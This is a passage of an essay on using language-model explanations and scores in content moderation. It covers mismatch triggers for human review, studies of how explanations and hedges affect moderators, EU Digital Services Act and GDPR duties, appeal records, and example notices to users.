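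The trigger detects a mismatch but doesn't show which side is wrong. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes models that checked a grader's criticism of a draft. In one case, a model correctly rejected the criticism in its reasons but recorded a verdict accepting it. In another, a model recorded the right verdict but gave reasons against it. The software should therefore send a mismatch to a reviewer instead of simply following the words.

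The number of mismatches also depends on the output format. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge answers against a list of criteria. In seven of eight settings, reasons written after the verdict supported it more often than reasons written before it, but the verdict-first format was the most accurate in only five. A platform that switched to the verdict-first format might see fewer mismatches and escalate fewer cases without a comparable drop in errors.

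### A pilot

A platform can test whether the trigger is worth having by measuring how many errors it catches per review. The platform would fix the prompt, the output order and the method for converting words to numbers, then draw 2,000 random items from the live queue. Reviewers would decide every item without seeing the model's output. The platform would again count separately any explanations that are too unclear to convert.

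Items that score between 0.1 and 0.5 go to a reviewer anyway, so the trigger only affects items outside that range. Here are invented results for 1,700 such items, using the costs from the first example.

| Action by score | Action by words | Items | Wrong actions | Errors caught per 100 reviews | Cost of errors avoided | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove | remove | 300 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 150 |
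| remove | leave or escalate | 80 | 32 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| leave | leave | 1,250 | 25 | 2 | 125 | 625 |
| leave | escalate or remove | 70 | 14 | 20 | 70 | 35 |

The trigger catches the most errors per review among removals with doubtful explanations, the group that includes the running case. But reviewing these removals costs more than it saves, because a wrongful removal costs only twice as much as a review and fewer than half of them are wrong. Reviewing items left up despite a worrying explanation is worthwhile, since one missed violation costs as much as ten reviews. On the platform where a wrongful removal costs 1.5, reviewing the same 80 removals would cost 40 and avoid errors worth 48. The pilot should therefore report results separately for removals and for items left up.

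With 14 errors in the pilot's 70 items, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. The reviews break even at 10%, just below that range. The platform can narrow the range by having people check more mismatches, as long as it keeps these separate from the random sample.

The trigger also has to work better than other ways of choosing the same number of items for review. The platform could compare it with reviewing the 150 items that have the highest expected cost according to the calibrated score, and with reviewing the 150 that a second model like Bachar's rates most likely to be wrong. It could then add the gap between words and score to that second model's inputs. If reviewers don't catch more errors per review, the other inputs already contain the useful information in the gap.

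A platform that already audits a random sample of automatic decisions can start by drawing part of that sample from the mismatches, without hiring anyone.

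## Using explanations with moderators, users and appeals

The same explanation may reach a reviewer who has to decide a case, a user who has lost an account, and someone who hears the appeal months later. The reviewer needs to see any uncertainty in the model's output before deciding. The user needs the platform's actual reasons, which the model's explanation may not include. For appeals and audits, the platform has to keep the original text uncorrected. One explanation can rarely meet all these needs, so it makes sense to prepare a separate text for each reader.

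### Helping a reviewer decide

Kath and colleagues expect models to help reviewers enforce policy more consistently by summarising long comment threads and video transcripts and explaining how they relate to the policy. But they cite a 2025 study by Meguellati, which found that models often soften or omit toxic words when they explain a text. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could therefore miss the words that break the rule.

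The best evidence that explanations save time comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and tagged, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. The rule text made no difference to their speed. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, with no significant change in accuracy. That would save about 370 hours over a million posts.

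Human annotators, not a model, made the highlights. The researchers deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong, but they note that the best published model at the time had an F1 score of only 53% on this task. A platform would have to check how well a current model does before expecting the same saving.

Explanations that argue for a conclusion can change the reader's judgement. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it was not. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with three ratings for each combination of tweet and explanation. The table gives the average ratings of tweets shown with the shorter explanations.

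| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal in the dataset | Tweets labelled hateful in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided explanations moved the ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in three of the four cases. Showing both sides barely changed the averages, but reading both takes longer. In a version with step-by-step reasoning, the two explanations together averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 raters didn't scroll far enough to read them in full.

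Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when most of the three raters who saw an explanation chose a different label from most of the three other raters who saw none. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree anyway, particularly since earlier annotators had been split on half of these tweets. The study had no second group without explanations to show how often this happens, so the 20% isn't an error rate. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of persuasion.

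Snapchat's moderators were no less accurate when the highlights were wrong, perhaps because professionals are harder to mislead. But the two studies also used different kinds of explanation, and a moderator can check a highlighted word with much less effort than a paragraph of argument. GPT-3 is also very old, and a current model would probably argue more convincingly.

Highlights may also make moderation less distressing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, 2023) had 283 crowdworkers review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Negative feelings, measured on a scale from 6 to 30, rose by 3.4 points among people who saw no explanation and by 1.7 among those who saw the influential words highlighted. A third group saw each tweet beside an edited version that the classifier no longer flagged. Their agreement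 with anti-Asian stereotypes rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 among people who saw no explanation. Some of the edited tweets were still arguably hateful, so seeing them unflagged may have made their content seem acceptable. Both effects were modest and the researchers compared many outcomes, so the study needs repeating with professional moderators.

### Hedges, length and reliance

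A reviewer who reads "no clear evidence" should rely less on the score, but people may not respond to hedges this way. The experiments that tested this used general-knowledge and medical questions, not moderation tasks.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanations and estimated how likely its answers were to be right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token-based confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

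The researchers then varied the wording of the explanations, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and their length. Weaker wording lowered people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and a level of certainty.

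To simulate wording that matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most of these readers knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Moderators know their policy and can open the posts, so a hedge that matches the model's confidence might help them more.

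*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a study where 404 participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI system, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
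|---|---|---|
| No access to the system | 58% | 74% |
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with unhedged answers. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so this doesn't show that a moderation model should write "I". In the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where it fell from 80% to 73%. An impersonal phrase such as "there is no clear evidence" may therefore work well enough.

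Hedges reduced the harm from wrong answers but did not remove it. On questions the system got wrong, people without access to it answered correctly 65% of the time. In the group with first-person hedges, the figure was 52% when the wrong answer carried a hedge and 44% when it did not. The system was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to improve the overall result.

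A later study with similar medical questions found no such gain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) divided 192 people into four groups. Three groups saw a model's uncertainty as numbers, one for the whole answer, one for each step of the reasoning and one for each word. The fourth saw no uncertainty. Accuracy was between 62% and 65% in the first three groups and 66% in the fourth, with no significant differences. Colouring the uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. A diagram of the reasoning with a number for each step reduced the share of questions on which people opened the linked sources from 56% to 32%.

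The model expressed its uncertainty in numbers and diagrams, not in hedges, so this isn't a failed replication of the 2024 result. The three displays also differed in how they calculated uncertainty and what else they showed, so the study can't isolate the effect of detail. But the finding is a good reason not to give moderators an elaborate map of the model's reasoning on the assumption that they will check more, since they may check less because the display looks complete.

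### What to show the reviewer

The mismatch in the running case is useful to a reviewer because a score of 0.7 beside "no clear evidence" is a reason to check what the score is based on. In the earlier tests, removing the line about user reports lowered the score to 0.45. The platform should show the reviewer that comparison and keep the model's doubt in its original words. If it rewrites the sentence as "this account probably coordinated with others", the reviewer can no longer see the mismatch and gets a one-sided argument of the kind that swayed the crowdworkers.

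The display should begin with the posts, the rule and the highlighted passages. Below these, it can list the model's findings with their sources, and the evidence the model lacked. These parts help reviewers find relevant facts and recognise a weak case. A fluent summary of why the account is guilty mainly makes the explanation more persuasive, and its length alone may make the score seem better supported.

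The platform can also hide the label, the score and any sentence that justifies them until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. It can then see where the reviewer and the model disagreed before either influenced the other. None of these experiments tested this order with professional moderators, and it adds a step to every case. A platform could try it on a random half of its queue and compare accuracy and review time between the two halves.

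### Telling a user why the platform acted

A user needs to know what the platform did, which rule it applied and what facts it relied on. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes this a legal duty for hosting services, which store content for their users. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service restricts content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, which includes some spam.

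Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a vendor's glossary, summarises what the statement must contain: the decision, its legal or contractual ground, the facts, any use of automated means to detect the content or decide the case, and the ways to challenge the decision. The Act requires the reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. It doesn't require the platform to publish the model's explanation or risk score.

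Sending the model's sentence to the owner of the removed account would be a mistake. The owner would learn that the platform removed the account without clear evidence, but not that other users' reports had decided the outcome. Replacing the sentence with "you took part in coordinated abuse" would be worse, because the platform would be claiming evidence it doesn't have. When the facts don't justify the action, rewording the notice won't help, and the platform has to change the action or find more evidence.

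The platform should write the notice from facts it has checked and leave out the model's speculation. It should normally withhold the identity of the people who reported the account, because the Act allows it to reveal this only where strictly necessary. Even the number of reports can identify someone if only one or two people could have made them. The platform should also leave out the score, because "70%" looks like a measured probability of guilt even when the score also reflects severity or has never been calibrated.

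None of the experiments tested notices to users. But if longer explanations seem more convincing whether or not they are right, a long notice might discourage justified appeals.

### How far the rulings on scoring reach

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice give people rights over automated scores. Both interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and arose from credit checks.

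The GDPR allows companies to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in certain circumstances and with safeguards. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. The agency therefore couldn't avoid the rule simply because the lender made the final decision.

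By analogy, a vendor that scores accounts for a platform might be making the decision if the platform nearly always follows the score. The running case doesn't need the analogy, because the platform's software both scores the account and removes it. Whether the removal affects the owner significantly enough is a harder question. The argument that it does is stronger if the owner earns a living through the account than if the software has hidden one comment.

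In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

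When this right covers a moderation decision, a model's rationale is a poor basis for the answer because it may omit what produced the score. For the removed account, an answer in the form the court suggested would be that the score would have stayed below the removal threshold without the user reports.

Neither judgment was about moderation, so how far they apply to it is debatable. The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons applies more clearly in most cases. It covers decisions by people as well as software, and it doesn't require the user to ask for reasons or the decision to have a significant effect.

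### Keeping a record for appeals and audits

A mismatch between the model's words and its score is evidence of how the system behaved, so nobody should edit it out of the record. Besides the outputs and versions mentioned earlier, the platform should keep the material the model received, including the line about user reports, because the posts may later disappear. It should also keep the text of the notice and a note of what the reviewer saw before deciding. These records contain personal data about the account's owner and the people who made reports, so the platform needs to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

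Asking the model to explain its decision again during an appeal doesn't replace this record. The model may give a different score the second time, and it can write plausible reasons for either label, so the new explanation is an argument about the case rather than evidence of what happened the first time.

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The reviewer should begin with the posts, the rule and the user's objection, because reading the model's explanation first may lead them to repeat its mistake. After reaching a view, they can check the model's original outputs to see whether any error came from the score, the evidence or the rule.

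The Act also requires regular public reports on moderation, which must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Very large platforms have to break these figures down by the EU's official languages. A measure of how often explanations match scores wouldn't meet this requirement, because an explanation can match its score even when the decision is wrong.

Appeals alone don't give an error rate for removals. Suppose software removes 10,000 accounts, 300 owners appeal and the platform restores 120 of those accounts. It has reversed 40% of the appealed decisions but only 1.2% of all removals. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen removals and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%. The 40% figure is too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and the 1.2% figure is too low because most owners never appealed. To estimate how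 many violations the software misses, reviewers need to check a separate sample of accounts it left up.

### A notice for the removed account

Here is a bad notice, assembled from the model's outputs:

> We have removed your account. Our AI system determined with 70% confidence that you took part in coordinated abuse. There is no clear evidence that you coordinated with others, though the pattern of your posts may suggest it.

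The notice presents the risk score as confidence in the owner's guilt, then contradicts it. It doesn't identify the rule or the posts, mention the user reports or explain how to appeal, and its last sentence gives the owner no information.

A better notice, with invented details, would be:

> On 3 October, our software removed your account in all countries, with no end date, under rule 4.2, which bans taking part in an organised campaign against one person. No employee reviewed the decision. Several users reported your account for coordinated abuse. Six of your posts, listed below, also resemble posts by other accounts about the same person. Without the reports, our software would not have removed your account. We have no messages or other direct evidence that you planned these posts with anyone. You can appeal free of charge until 3 April, using the link below. An employee will read your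 appeal and decide. It would help to know how you came to write the listed posts. You can also take the case to a certified dispute settlement body or to court.

Anyone drafting this notice will see that the removal depends on reports nobody has checked. Before sending the notice, the platform should have a reviewer compare the listed posts with those of the other accounts. If the reviewer finds only a resemblance, the platform should restore the account and tell the owner that the removal was a mistake.
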